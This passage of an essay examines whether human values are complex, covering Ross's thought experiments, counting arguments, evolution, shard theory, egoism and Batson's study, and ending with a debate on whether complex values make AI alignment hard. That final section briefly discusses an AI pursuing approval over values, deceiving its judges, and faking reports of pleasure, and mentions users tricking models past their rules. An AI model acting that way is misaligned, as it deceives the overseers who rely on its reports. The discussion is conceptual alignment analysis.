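4. Many of them need a long definition, so a complete statement of what is good is long.

Ross supported his list with pairs of imaginary universes. In one pair, both universes contain the same amount of pleasure, but everyone in the first is virtuous and everyone in the second is vicious. If you think the first is better, you value virtue apart from pleasure. In another pair, both universes contain the same amount of virtue, but pleasure is widespread in one and pain in the other. If you prefer the pleasant one, you value pleasure apart from virtue.

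Ross's method is sound in principle because he changes one factor and holds the other fixed. But people may not be able to imagine what he asks. A universe full of cruel people ordinarily contains a lot of misery, so a reader who is told that it is as pleasant as the other universe may still be reacting to victims that Ross has ruled out.

Arbital tests attempted reductions in a similar way. Someone might say that people value freedom only as a means to happiness, since a little more freedom often makes people happier. But a powerful enough agent that cared only about happiness would find better means, such as huge numbers of brains set to maximum happiness. If you object to that world because nobody in it is free, you don't value freedom only as a means. This test uses the same sort of far-fetched case as the experience machine, so the argument from lists isn't independent of the argument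 from counterexamples, and a bias in how we judge strange worlds would weaken both.

A monist can also explain why the list seems right without accepting it, and Heathwood describes two ways to do so. First, people often mistake a reliable means for an end. If learning something nearly always brings pleasure, we may come to think that knowledge is good in itself. Second, believing that certain things are valuable might have helped our ancestors survive, whether or not the belief was true. Monists have to be careful with the evolutionary explanation, because it applies just as well to the belief that pleasure is good.

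If people mistake means for ends, the things they list should usually be pleasant, and most of Frankena's items are. But pluralists expect this too, since people tend to enjoy getting what they think is good. So the pleasantness of the items is little evidence either way, and the argument depends on the unusual cases where one of these things occurs without pleasure, or pleasure without any of them.

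Some reductions do work. Ross left aesthetic enjoyment off his list of goods because he thought it was a blend of pleasure and insight into the thing enjoyed, both of which he had already counted. Frankena's list includes happiness, contentment and "pleasures and satisfactions" as well as beauty and aesthetic experience, and a philosopher could probably shorten it in the same way. Reducing a handful of goods to one would be a big further step.

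Monists complain more generally that a list of goods doesn't explain why it includes those goods and not others. For example, a list might include accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and close relationships, but not self-respect. An explanation would presumably name a feature that all five share, and that feature would then be the one thing that makes them good. Pluralists reply that monists also have trouble explaining why their single good is the only one. Heathwood thinks the complaint fails if this reply is right, and is otherwise a reason for monism, but not a decisive one.

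The success of simple theories in science is at most a weak reason to expect that human values have a simple statement. Scientists trust simple theories partly because such theories have often predicted new observations. Theories of value have no similar record, as Dawid and colleagues noted about philosophical theories in general, so the usual case for simplicity may apply to facts but not to values.

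In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton described an intuition that supports monism about a person's own welfare. It seems wrong to say that something is good for you if it would not appeal to you at all, even when you were rational and fully aware of it. This intuition favours desire theories and conflicts with any list of goods that benefit everyone regardless of their attitudes. Heathwood notes that there is no matching intuition about what makes the world as a whole better. Pluralism is therefore better supported as a view about the goodness of outcomes than as a view about what is good for a person.

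Pluralists sometimes cite regret as evidence that there is more than one kind of good. If you spend the day on the beach instead of discussing philosophy, you can reasonably feel that you have missed something, even if the beach was the better choice. You wouldn't feel this after choosing a large milkshake over a medium one. But Heathwood observes that a hedonist can explain this regret as well, because the pleasures of sunbathing and of argument are so unlike each other. The regret therefore doesn't favour several kinds of good over one.

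Even if pluralism is true, how long a complete statement of human values must be depends on whether it is written for people or for a computer. Frankena's whole list takes fewer than a hundred words, and most adults know roughly what he meant. Arbital claims that nobody could write it as one page of computer code, because a program has to spell out what separates, say, a real friendship from a worthless imitation. This is plausible, but the length of the list isn't much of a reason to believe it, since even a single item, such as pleasure or friendship, would make the program long if its definition were long.

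### Counting the possible value systems

A third argument, which doesn't depend on failed proposals, is that hardly any possible value systems are simple, so ours probably isn't unless there is some special reason to think it is. Arbital illustrates this with strings of 1,000 bytes (a byte is eight bits, enough for one typed letter). Almost none of these strings has a description even ten bytes shorter than the string itself.

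The counting argument, that almost no long string has a short description, is about strings chosen at random. A table of Mars's position in the sky each night for a century would fill far more than 1,000 bytes, yet it has a short description because a few laws of motion produced it. Before Kepler and Newton, someone could have used the counting argument to conclude that the planets follow no simple rule.

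A person's answer depends almost entirely on how she spreads her prior over the possibilities. Let a simple statement be one of less than 100 bytes, about as long as a sentence. The last column of the table shows her new probability after she sees evidence that is ten times as likely if no simple statement exists:

| How she spreads her prior | Prior chance of a simple statement | Chance after the evidence |
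|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all strings of 1,000 bytes | Below 1 in 10^2167 | Below 1 in 10^2168 |
| Evenly over description lengths up to 1,000 bytes | 10% | 1% |
| Evenly over orders of magnitude, from 1 byte to 1,000 | 67% | 17% |

With the first prior, the failed proposals make no practical difference, because the counting has already settled the question. With the last, the kind Cotton-Barratt used for effort, a simple statement was likely before any proposals failed. She can't choose a prior by counting, because the choice depends on how human values arose.

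Defenders of the counting argument say we do know that accidental detail affects every part of how people decide. Human brains are unlike a machine that an engineer could build with one explicit goal in a labelled place. On this view, expecting all that detail to add up to one simple goal is like expecting the air molecules in a room to line up on a grid.

Most of that detail may have nothing to do with values, though. Some people with Tourette's syndrome swear involuntarily, which doesn't mean they value swearing. A full description of such a person's brain would have to include the tic, but a description of what they care about would leave it out. To conclude that human values have no simple statement, a defender of the argument has to show that much of the remaining detail describes people's values and not just their behavior.

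The string argument also assumes some of what it is meant to prove. If human values consist of many independent facts, then by definition no short rule generates them, and the counting adds no further support. If the facts aren't independent, random strings are the wrong comparison.

### What people would keep after reflection

The tic raises a more general doubt about all three arguments. They start from what people seem to value now, but our real values might be the ones we would endorse after thinking carefully and resolving our conflicts, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Much of the apparent complexity could disappear in that process.

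Boredom is an example. People feel it and act on it, and a world in which everyone happily repeated one experience forever seems bleak to most of us. But people also often wish they got bored less easily. Someone who asked herself why we should keep boredom might decide that she disliked the repetitive world only because it looked too easy, and that she didn't want to base her values on that.

An obvious reply is that people would, on reflection, refuse to give up their sympathy for others or their wish for varied experiences. People tend to hold on to values like these, since a person who loves her children wants to go on loving them. But people also tend to hold on to their beliefs, and that tendency is a poor reason for keeping a false one.

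The values people hold after careful reflection may depend on how they begin. Someone who first strengthens her defences against oversimplifying could end up with complex values, while someone who first discards every value he can't justify could end up with simple ones. If so, "human values" doesn't refer to a single thing with a single description length, and each side may be right about some people.

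Reflection might also give too much weight to neatness. The philosopher Carlsmith discusses the opposite policy of keeping your intuitions as they are and accepting whatever account of value fits them, however complicated. He considers two objections. The first is that slaveholders could have defended their views the same way, since the policy never corrects intuitions that start out wrong. The second is that the resulting account has no compact description and looks over-fitted. The first objection shows a real fault, but the second does so only if there is a separate reason to think the truth about value is compact.

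Even a simple-sounding theory would need more detail. A utilitarian who wants to maximise pleasure has to decide what counts as pleasure, whether two identical minds count twice, whether to maximise the total or the average, and what to do if the universe is infinite. Changing one answer can change which world is best. Utilitarians have argued over such questions for decades without producing a theory precise enough to settle every case, though until recently few had a reason to attempt one.

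This shows that "maximise pleasure" is incomplete, but it is much weaker evidence that a complete statement would be long. If 20 questions each needed a sentence to answer, the full theory would fit on a page. That is much longer than a slogan but probably far shorter than a specification of everything on Frankena's list.

### Three claims about simple statements

People who say that human values have no simple statement could mean that nobody has found one, that none fits all our intuitions, or that none is true. The evidence for each is different.

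People have not agreed on a simple statement of human values, but someone may already have found one. In Plato's *Philebus*, written more than two thousand years ago, one character holds that the good is pleasure, while Socrates defends knowledge and intelligence. If the hedonist was right, people have had a simple statement since antiquity and have failed only to agree on it.

The detection probability must therefore include the chance that philosophers would recognise the right answer. Suppose, for illustration, that if a simple true statement exists, there is a 90% chance that someone has proposed it, and a 30% chance that the proposal would have won general agreement by now. The detection probability is then 27%, and the lack of agreement favours there being no simple statement by a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. This would lower the probability that a simple statement exists from 67%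 to 59%. Pluralists haven't won general agreement either, and Arbital admits that there is "no central demonstration" that every simple proposal must fail.

Almost certainly, no simple statement fits all our intuitions, because some of them contradict each other. Muehlhauser and Helm cite well-known experiments in which people's preferences are inconsistent, and no consistent theory can agree with inconsistent judgements, however long it is. The lack of a simple fit would be evidence that human values are complex only if longer theories fitted our reliable judgements much better than short ones do. They probably do fit somewhat better, since Ross's list gives reasonable answers in several cases where hedonism doesn't. But a longer theory nearly always fits better, even when the extra detail only reproduces errors in those judgements.

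Whether any simple statement of human values is true depends partly on what makes a statement about value true. If pleasure is good regardless of what anyone thinks, the disorder of human motives is irrelevant. If the truth is whatever people would endorse after reflection, their motives matter a great deal, and it is reasonable to expect many of them to survive that reflection. Arbital concedes that nobody can establish the thesis definitively without first settling this question.

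The counterexamples are good evidence against particular principles. For simple hedonism to be true, many people would have to be badly wrong about the experience machine, the genie and Ross's universes. But the counterexamples are only moderate evidence that no simple principle is true, because many of them depend on our judgements about bizarre worlds. If there is a 20% chance that those judgements are wrong in a way that would make even a true principle look false, more cases of the same kind cannot raise the likelihood ratio above 5. Someone who began 67% confident that some simple principle is true should then still be at least 29% confident. To go much lower, they would need a different sort of evidence, such as an account of how people came to have the values they do.

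## Whether complex values can come from one simple source

How people came to have their values might explain why nobody has found a short statement of them. But a thing's cause can be much simpler than its description. A plate breaks because someone drops it, but a description of where every fragment landed would be long. A cause can also be more complicated than the description. The rules of chess fit on a page, although they came from centuries of changes by players in many countries.

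People who overlook this difference sometimes argue as follows:

1. Human values are complex.
2. A simple source cannot yield complex results.
3. So human values have no single simple source.

The first premise is the complexity-of-value thesis. *Complexity of value*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, describes this as the view that there is no reason to expect our basic values to reduce to any one thing or to each other. Even if that is right, the conclusion also depends on the second premise, and whether that premise is true depends on what counts as the source.

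### What a simple rule can produce

Description length gives the second premise an exact form. If a rule f turns an input x into an output y, then

K(y) ≤ K(f) + K(x) + c

where K is description length and c is a constant. The inequality holds because you can always describe the output by describing the rule and the input and adding an instruction to apply one to the other. The constant is the length of that instruction. (As in Levin's search, no program may be the beginning of another, so that a computer can tell where the rule ends and the input starts.)

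Suppose the rule takes 2,000 bits, the input 500 and the instruction 100. The output then has a description of at most 2,600 bits, however long the output is. So the second premise is true if "source" means the rule and its input together, but false if it means the rule alone, because a simple rule can pass on the complexity of its input. For example, "copy what you are given" is a very simple rule, but if you apply it to a record of a million coin flips, the result is as complex as the record.

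A simple rule with almost no input can also produce results that only look complex. A program of a few hundred characters can print the first million digits of pi. Someone who didn't know where the digits came from could run the usual statistical tests for randomness, find no pattern, and wrongly conclude that they had no simple source.

Picking out one part of a simple thing can take a lot of information. Your seven-digit phone number almost certainly appears somewhere in pi, but the position where it first appears is usually a number of about seven digits, so giving the position saves nothing. Similarly, even if the universe's laws and starting state were very simple, a description of human beings would still have to locate them among everything that happened, and that could take a great many bits.

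The inequality sets only an upper limit, so a complex input can lead to a simple output. In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010), the computer engineer Wei Dai accepts that human values are complex but denies that a future built on them must be complex. He imagines an alien with all the values of a typical human and one more, an overwhelming wish to fill the universe with matter that does nothing but experience pleasure. As long as it can't do this, the alien lives much as we do. If it gained the power, it would create a very simple universe, even though its values are at least as complex as ours.

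Wei Dai suspects that something similar could be true of people. Most of our desires take few resources to satisfy. Someone with a whole galaxy would soon have all the food and comfort she wanted, and would use the rest for the few desires she could never fully satisfy. He is unsure whether human values work like this. People's other values may also affect how they want the rest of the galaxy used.

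Inferring complex values from complex behaviour is just as risky. A Go program whose only objective is winning can play very intricate games. Even perfect play can be described briefly, as an exhaustive search, though no computer could finish that search.

### Evolution and its single measure

Natural selection is the best-known candidate for a simple source of human values. *Thou Art Godshatter* (Yudkowsky, 2007) starts from the fact that selection within a species spreads genes by a single measure, the number of copies they leave. Inclusive genetic fitness is a version of this measure that counts copies in relatives as well as in descendants. No one had an explicit concept of it before the twentieth century. People who learn about it seldom make it their goal, and they use contraception and eat sweets that don't benefit them.

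A creature that cared only about its genetic fitness is possible in principle. It wouldn't need hunger to make it eat, because it would know that it couldn't have more children if it starved. It wouldn't need curiosity either, if it knew that investigating things tends to lead to more descendants. A grandmother of this kind would look after her grandchildren until her illnesses burdened the family more than her help benefited it, and then she would kill herself.

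Yudkowsky gives two reasons why humans didn't turn out like this. The first is that animals learned from rewards long before any could reason about distant consequences. Eating sugar in autumn can help an animal store fat, survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. No early brain could have worked that out, but an animal that enjoys sweet things will look for more anyway.

The second reason is that selection has no foresight and works by small changes. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the food, sex and status that their brains already rewarded. Yudkowsky describes the result as "One pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire." Replacing all those rewards with a single goal would have required a complete redesign, as well as knowledge that nobody had until the last century or so, when biologists worked out the full range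 of causes of reproductive success.

An imaginary person who wanted only to maximize her reproductive fitness would live in the same complicated world as we do, but she would have one simple goal and many beliefs about how to achieve it. So complex surroundings don't by themselves produce complex values. In humans, much of the information about what helped our ancestors reproduce ended up in desires, while in her it would all be in beliefs, so she could stop seeking sugar as soon as she learned that it no longer helped.

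Natural selection is a single source in the sense that it sorts genes by the same measure in every species. But that measure alone doesn't determine what a creature will want. Foxes evolved to catch rabbits and rabbits evolved to escape foxes because selection had different inputs in each species, including ancestry, food, enemies and chance mutations. The effects of historical accidents can last a very long time. The human retina, for instance, still has its wiring in front of the cells that detect light.

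In the inequality, f is selection by reproductive success and x is everything that selection acted on over billions of years. Because x is so long, a short f is compatible with values of almost any complexity. Evolution is therefore a clear counterexample to the second premise if "source" means only the rule f.

Widespread contraception is very good evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that people don't aim at genetic fitness. It is weaker evidence for his claim that they have many separate aims, because a creature that wanted only pleasure would use contraception too. Yudkowsky explains why evolution could have left us with many desires, but he doesn't count them, and his "a thousand" is a figure of speech.

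### Simple rewards and a lifetime of experience

Genes are only part of what shapes a brain. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes. An adult brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections between its cells. If each connection held only one independent bit, the brain would contain more than 16,000 times as much information as the genome, and almost all of it would have to come from experience or from chance events as the brain grew. Much of that information may be irrelevant to values, but there is still a lot of room for values that the genes don't specify.

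Quintin Pope and Alex Turner propose a way for experience to shape human values. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, summarized their idea in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). In their theory, human values are "shards", influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts.

When you tell a joke and your friend smiles, your brain's reward centre becomes active. Your brain then strengthens the thoughts that came just before the reward, such as the decision to see your friend or tell the joke, and applies them to similar situations. After many such events, you have a shard, which is a lasting tendency, in the right circumstances, to choose plans that involve your friends. Other rewards build other shards, and when several are active at once, they compete over what you do.

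The theory starts fairly simply, with some crude reward circuits and a general way of learning from them. The rest comes from a person's experiences. Two people with identical reward circuits could end up devoted to different friends, teams and causes, because different people and events set off their rewards. Language models are similarly trained with a simple objective on an enormous input.

Pope and Turner argue that most values have to form like this because genes can't refer to concepts a person hasn't learned yet. A child learns what death is, and the cells that come to represent the idea probably differ between brains, so genes can't contain an instruction to connect those cells to fear.

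Critics object that the same reasoning would imply that genes can't build hearts or retinas. Genes build both without a plan of the finished organ, because selection keeps the variants that work. This shows that genes can produce very complicated structures, but it doesn't fully answer the argument, since a retina develops in much the same place in everyone and a learned concept may not. Genes could still make a fear of death likely indirectly, for example by making people afraid of things that usually come with dying.

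Another objection, based on twin studies, is that genes shouldn't make as much difference as they do if people learn their values from scratch. In 2015, Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined fifty years of these studies, covering 17,804 traits, and found that genetic differences accounted for 49% of the variation on average. Researchers have found that political and religious attitudes are partly heritable too.

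But heritability measures how far genes explain the differences between people, not how a trait develops. Genes build our fingers, for instance, yet the number of fingers has low heritability, because most people with fewer than ten lost some in accidents. Values, conversely, can be heritable even if they are learned. If one person's genes make company more rewarding than another's do, the two may learn from experience to value different things.

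Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, believes that genes predict a good deal of personality, with parents making little difference within the normal range, and that people's goals and preferences develop through learning during their lives. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he argues that these beliefs are compatible if genes set the rewards and people largely seek out for themselves the experiences they find rewarding.

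A more damaging objection is that the reward circuits may not be simple. They respond to food, warmth, sex, status and company, among other things, and they change with age, for example at puberty. Describing them might take thousands of lines of computer code. That is far less than it would take to describe everything an adult cares about, but it is a lot for one simple source. Shard theory also has no precise mathematical form, so nobody can yet use it to predict how many shards a person has or to identify one in a brain scan.

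### One motive behind all the others

Philosophers have long debated a different kind of single source, a motive behind everything people do. Psychological egoism is the view that every ultimate desire is for some benefit to oneself. An ultimate desire is for something wanted for its own sake, whereas an instrumental desire is for a means to something else. Psychological hedonism is the more specific view that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and freedom from pain. Both are claims about what motivates people, so they could be true even if pleasure isn't the only thing worth having.

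The philosopher John Stuart Mill wanted to show that happiness, which he understood as pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing people desire as an end. Virtue was a problem for this view because some people clearly love it for its own sake. In *Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility Is Susceptible*, a chapter of his *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill replied that virtue starts out as a means to happiness and can become a part of it. He compared virtue with money, which is originally no more desirable than shiny pebbles. Because money buys pleasant things, people come to want it for its own sake, sometimes intensely.

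In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore called this a "naked and glaring contradiction". If pleasure is the only thing people desire, they can't also desire virtue and money for their own sake. Saying that these things become parts of happiness doesn't help, he thought, because a coin in a miser's chest is not part of anyone's pleasant feelings.

Mill's defenders can still hold that happiness is the only thing people desire for itself if they don't take his talk of virtue as a part of happiness entirely literally. 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill’s Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2019) describes this reading. Taken literally, his talk of parts makes "happiness" a name for a collection of things that people want for their own sakes. That fails Heathwood's test for monism, as "pleasure or knowledge" does, because no single explanation covers why people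 want each thing in the collection.

Moore's criticism is weaker against Mill's account of where desires come from. A miser may have begun to save because money bought pleasant things, and now keep saving even when it makes him miserable. Pleasure would then be the origin of his love of money but not its present aim. Shard theory gives much the same account, in which a reward strengthens a tendency that then persists without being a desire for the reward. On this account, one source can produce many ultimate desires.

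More than a century before Mill, Butler, in *Five Sermons*, had argued that a wish for happiness can't be the only desire a person has. Joseph Butler, an English clergyman who preached the sermons in the 1720s, distinguished self-love, the general desire for one's own happiness, from particular appetites and affections, which are for external things such as food or another person's good. His argument can be set out in four steps:

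1. Self-love aims at happiness.
2. Happiness consists in getting things for which we have particular desires.
3. Someone with no particular desires would have no way to be happy, and self-love would give her nothing to pursue.
4. So people must have other desires besides self-love.

Butler pointed out that eating food gives us pleasure and swallowing a stone doesn't, and he thought this was because we have an appetite for food and not for stones.

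The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson objected in *Unto Others* (1998) that Butler's conclusion doesn't refute hedonism. A hedonist can agree that people desire food and add that they want it only to end the unpleasantness of hunger. The second step is also too strong, because some pleasures come without any earlier desire, such as the smell of lilac from a garden you didn't know was there.

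Butler's argument does show that "seek your own happiness" is an incomplete description of what a person will do. Someone who knew only that you seek your own happiness couldn't tell whether you'd prefer food or stones. They would also need a list of what you enjoy, which could be very long. So even if hedonism is true, having a single motive doesn't make a person's behaviour or tastes simple.

### An evolutionary argument against hedonism

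Sober and Wilson then gave their own argument, using the care of children as the main example. Parents who reliably help a child in danger leave more descendants, so selection should favour whatever motives make them do it. A purely hedonistic parent helps only because helping feels better than not helping. Believing that her child is in danger has to distress her, and she has to believe that helping is the best way to end that distress. If a parent also cares about the child for its own sake, the belief that it is in danger can move her to help directly.

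They give three reasons to expect selection to favour the second parent:

1. **Reliability:** each extra link in the hedonist's chain is another place where it can fail, and a parent with both motives has a backup.
2. **Availability:** even a hedonistic parent has to want her child to be safe, as a means to her own comfort, so evolution could already produce brains with desires about children.
3. **Cost:** there is no obvious reason why caring about the child directly should use much more energy.

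Suppose each link in the chain works 98% of the time. The hedonistic parent, who depends on two links, fails in about 4% of emergencies, and a parent with only the direct motive fails in 2%. If the two mechanisms fail independently, a parent with both fails in fewer than one emergency in a thousand.

The argument's weakest point is its assumption that the hedonist's extra links often fail. If danger to a child almost always causes overwhelming distress, as it seems to in most parents, the direct motive adds little. The backup also helps less if both mechanisms tend to fail together, for example when the parent is exhausted. Yudkowsky's account of evolution also suggests that selection often reuses an existing reward system when a cleaner design would work better. The argument makes a purely hedonistic psychology less likely, but how much less depends on failure rates that nobody has measured.

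### Batson's experiment with Elaine

The psychologist Daniel Batson tried to test egoism in the laboratory. One egoistic explanation of kindness is that other people's suffering upsets us, and we help to stop feeling upset. If so, people should help less when they can easily walk away. Batson reasoned that people who want to help for the sufferer's sake have no such reason to leave, because leaving does nothing for the sufferer.

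In an experiment that Batson and colleagues published in 1981, 44 women at the University of Kansas watched what they believed was live video of a student called Elaine receiving electric shocks. The video was a recording, and Elaine was acting. She was supposed to go through ten rounds of shocks, but after two she appeared to be suffering, and the researchers asked each woman whether she would take Elaine's place.

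Batson and colleagues varied two things. They told half the women that they would have to watch only the first two rounds, which made escape easy, and the other half that they would have to watch all ten. They also showed each woman a questionnaire about Elaine's values and interests, which they had filled in to be either very like her own answers or very unlike them. They expected similarity to increase empathy. With 11 women in each group, these were the numbers who agreed to take the shocks:

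| | Elaine seemed similar | Elaine seemed different |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to leave | 10 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Hard to leave | 9 of 11 | 7 of 11 |

Among women who thought Elaine was different from them, far fewer helped when they could leave easily, as the egoistic explanation predicts. Women who thought she was similar helped at almost the same rate either way. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of easy escape on the women who thought she was similar. But if easy escape had lowered their helping as much as it did among the other women, the chance that ten or more of the 11 who could leave easily would have agreed to help is less than one in a thousand.

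Egoists reply that a woman who is free to go home may still expect to feel guilty all day if she doesn't help someone so like herself, or proud if she does. Either motive would lead her to take the shocks. Robert Cialdini and colleagues suggested in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. Batson's group tested this by telling some people that their mood would soon improve anyway, and those with high empathy still helped at a high rate.

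The replies show that one experiment can rule out only the egoistic explanations that predict a different result. In this experiment, the women probably didn't help just so they could stop watching. If an egoist can explain any result by proposing a new self-interested motive, the results can't be evidence for or against egoism. Sober and Wilson thought that Batson's work had refuted some simple forms of egoism but not others, which is why they turned to evolution.

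Even if we knew whether psychological egoism is true, we would know little about how long a complete description of human motives must be. If some people sometimes care about others for their own sake, egoism is false, but the description might need only two short statements instead of one. If egoism is true, the list of what gives people pleasure could still be enormous.

### Which single sources remain possible

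"One source" can therefore mean several things, and the complexity of human values rules out only the last claim in this table:

| Claim about the source | Compatible with complex values? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by one measure shaped our basic drives | Yes | Strong, though the measure needs a long history to act on |
| People form their values by learning from a few simple rewards | Yes | Plausible, but the rewards may not be few or simple |
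| Pleasure is the origin of all our desires | Yes | Unsettled; Mill describes how it could happen |
| Each person's own pleasure is their only ultimate aim | Yes | Batson's experiments and the evolutionary argument count against it |
| Everything that shaped our values has a short description | No | None needed, because the inequality rules it out |

The failure to find a short statement of human values is very weak evidence against a simple process behind them. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that people form values by a simple learning rule and by a complicated one. Because experience is so varied, she thinks there is a 95% chance that the resulting values have no short statement if the rule is simple, and a 99% chance if it is complicated. Even learning for certain that no short statement exists would lower her probability for the simple rule only from 50% to 49%.

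Even if all our values came from a single source, it wouldn't follow that they can be stated briefly. A monist might say that only pleasure is good because all our other values grew out of it. By the same reasoning, only genetic fitness would be good, since the capacity for pleasure evolved because it helped our ancestors reproduce. Few people accept that conclusion. Similarly, a miser who traces his love of money to the things it once bought still doesn't know whether he should keep loving money.

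There may still be a short statement of the values that matter morally. According to the LessWrong entry, someone could coherently hold that only a manageable subset of human values is morally relevant. Anyone defending that view would need a reason for leaving out the rest, and the history of how people acquired their values doesn't provide one.

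## Whether complex values make alignment a hard problem

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Some people expect it to be hard because human values are complex, and others because nobody has found a simple way to do it. These are separate arguments, and either could fail even if the other holds.

### From complex values to a hard problem

Yudkowsky (2011), in *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, argued from the complexity of values. The reasoning can be set out like this:

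1. Human values are complex, so a complete statement of them would be long.
2. If a very powerful AI had a goal that left out part of that statement, it would probably create a future that people would find nearly worthless.
3. So its makers have to give it a goal that includes all the important detail.
4. Doing that is hard.

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you ask a machine to move her away from the building's centre. The machine could do that by throwing her out of the building. You also wanted her alive and unhurt, but you didn't say so, and you would mind many other outcomes that you didn't think to mention.

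Even if the first three steps are right, the fourth depends on the premise that whatever takes a long time to state is hard to convey. The phone company's clerk is a counterexample, since she conveys half a million numbers by copying them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, gave a better counterexample in its 2017 research agenda. Nobody can realistically write down a rule that picks out the cats in a pile of photographs, but people can write a program that learns to do it from examples. MIRI concluded that an AI would likewise have to learn what its operators want.

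Arbital limits the complexity thesis to an AI that takes no further information from humans once it is finished. The thesis therefore doesn't rule out an AI that keeps learning from people, whose makers don't have to write the long statement of human values themselves.

Developers may not need a full account of human values to make an AI safe. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, argues that an AI's motives need not be especially human-like, as long as they add up to safe behaviour in every dangerous situation the AI actually meets. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect catastrophe, Yudkowsky says that by "alignment" he means only an AI that isn't almost certain to kill everyone, not one with exact human values. He thinks current techniques won't achieve even that. But "don't kill everyone" is much shorter than a full account of what people value,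 so if it is hard to achieve, the length of the full account can't be the main reason.

### What language models learned about values

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that language models had made part of the problem easier than MIRI's researchers expected. He distinguished understanding human values from specifying them and from caring about them. An AI understands them if it can work out what people want. Its makers have specified them if they have a function they can consult to find out how good any outcome is. The AI cares about them if it tries to bring about the outcomes the function rates highly. Understanding isn't enough for specification, because an AI that knows what people want might lie about it or say nothing.

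Barnett's claim was about specification. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. He expected people would soon be able to ask a later model whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. If so, the complexity of values shows only that an AI must learn them from data. That rules out extremely naive approaches but doesn't tell us much about whether alignment is hard.

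He had evidence that MIRI's researchers once expected specification to be difficult. In 2016 one of them, Nate Soares, wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the next year, Soares said the enchanted broom in *Fantasia* was a fairly realistic picture of AI. Mickey Mouse tells the broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. In 2010 someone remarked that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said."

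Yudkowsky answered in the comments on Barnett's essay that he had never thought a superintelligent AI would struggle to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part was shaping what the AI prefers, and complex values made that harder because there was more to get right. Barnett replied that he had never said anyone doubted a superintelligence would understand people. His point was that AI developers could now consult a usable statement of values, long before any superintelligence existed.

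Another commenter suggested a more precise way to put the question, which is to ask how complex a goal is for an AI that already has a detailed model of the world. Write V for a statement of human values and M for the AI's model. Then

K(V) ≤ K(M) + K(V given M) + c

where K(V given M) is the length of the shortest program that produces V if it can look things up in M. Even if V is enormous, K(V given M) can be tiny. A library of a million books holds more text than anyone could dictate, but 20 bits are enough to pick out one of the books, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million.

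Once a model has learned about human values, the instruction that points to them could be very short. In the comments, someone imagined a line of code that calls GPT and asks it what is good. A critic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also short, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model built into the AI could follow all of the AI's reasoning.

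That is a good reply to the phone example, but it doesn't explain how to make the AI act on the answer or how to pick the right 20 bits. "Do what people value" and "do what gets people's approval" are both short instructions for an AI with a good model of humanity. They recommend the same action in almost every ordinary case, so an AI could learn either one from the same training. They recommend different actions once the AI can deceive the people who judge it.

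An AI could learn the wrong goal even if human values were simple. If people valued only pleasure, for example, an AI could learn to cause reports of pleasure instead, and its makers might not notice until it could produce the reports without the pleasure. Complex values probably make such mistakes more likely, because a wrong goal can differ from the right one in more details. But most of the difficulty Yudkowsky describes in his reply doesn't depend on complexity.

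Barnett was right that putting a long statement of values into a usable form turned out to be much easier than many people had expected. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, said that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language ability so early. But Yudkowsky was right that a system can give good answers about values without being motivated by them. His original argument that alignment is hard because values are complex is therefore weaker than it looked in 2011, although alignment could still be hard for the other reasons he gives.

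Barnett offered to bet on his prediction, which would fail if capable models kept misjudging outcomes that ordinary people judge correctly. It would also be in doubt if the models judged everyday cases well but became unreliable when another program searched for outcomes they rated highly. Accuracy on everyday cases is not enough to support his conclusion, because a powerful AI that used the models' ratings as its goal would be doing that kind of search.

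Evidence that would count against Yudkowsky's side is harder to specify. Vojta Kovarik, who shares the view that predicting preferences was never the problem, gave one example. Users can often trick language models into ignoring their rules, and he said he would reconsider if developers could prevent this without adding separate filters to the input or output. More generally, the view would lose support if models kept pursuing what their makers intended as they became more capable and met situations unlike their training.

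Another commenter asked how anyone knows that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Anyone confident of this should be able to name something that would look different if they were wrong. A defender of Yudkowsky can answer that today's models don't resemble the powerful systems he is worried about. But if nothing today's models do could count against his view, nobody can cite their behaviour in support of it.

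### No simple solution so far

Some people argue that alignment must be hard because nobody has found a simple way to do it, but Yudkowsky thinks simple solutions probably exist. In *AGI Ruin* he imagines receiving a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that work in practice. He thinks people could then probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. For him, alignment is hard in the sense that people are unlikely to find those ideas in time. They can't learn by trial and error in the usual way, because failing on the first really dangerous attempt would be fatal.

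The failure to find a simple solution is stronger evidence that alignment is hard if many people have looked for one. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* counted about 300 alignment researchers worldwide, outnumbered roughly 300 to 1 by people making AI more capable. The OpenAI team working on methods for aligning much more powerful systems had about seven members. The field has grown since, but it was still this small after more than a decade of public argument about the problem.

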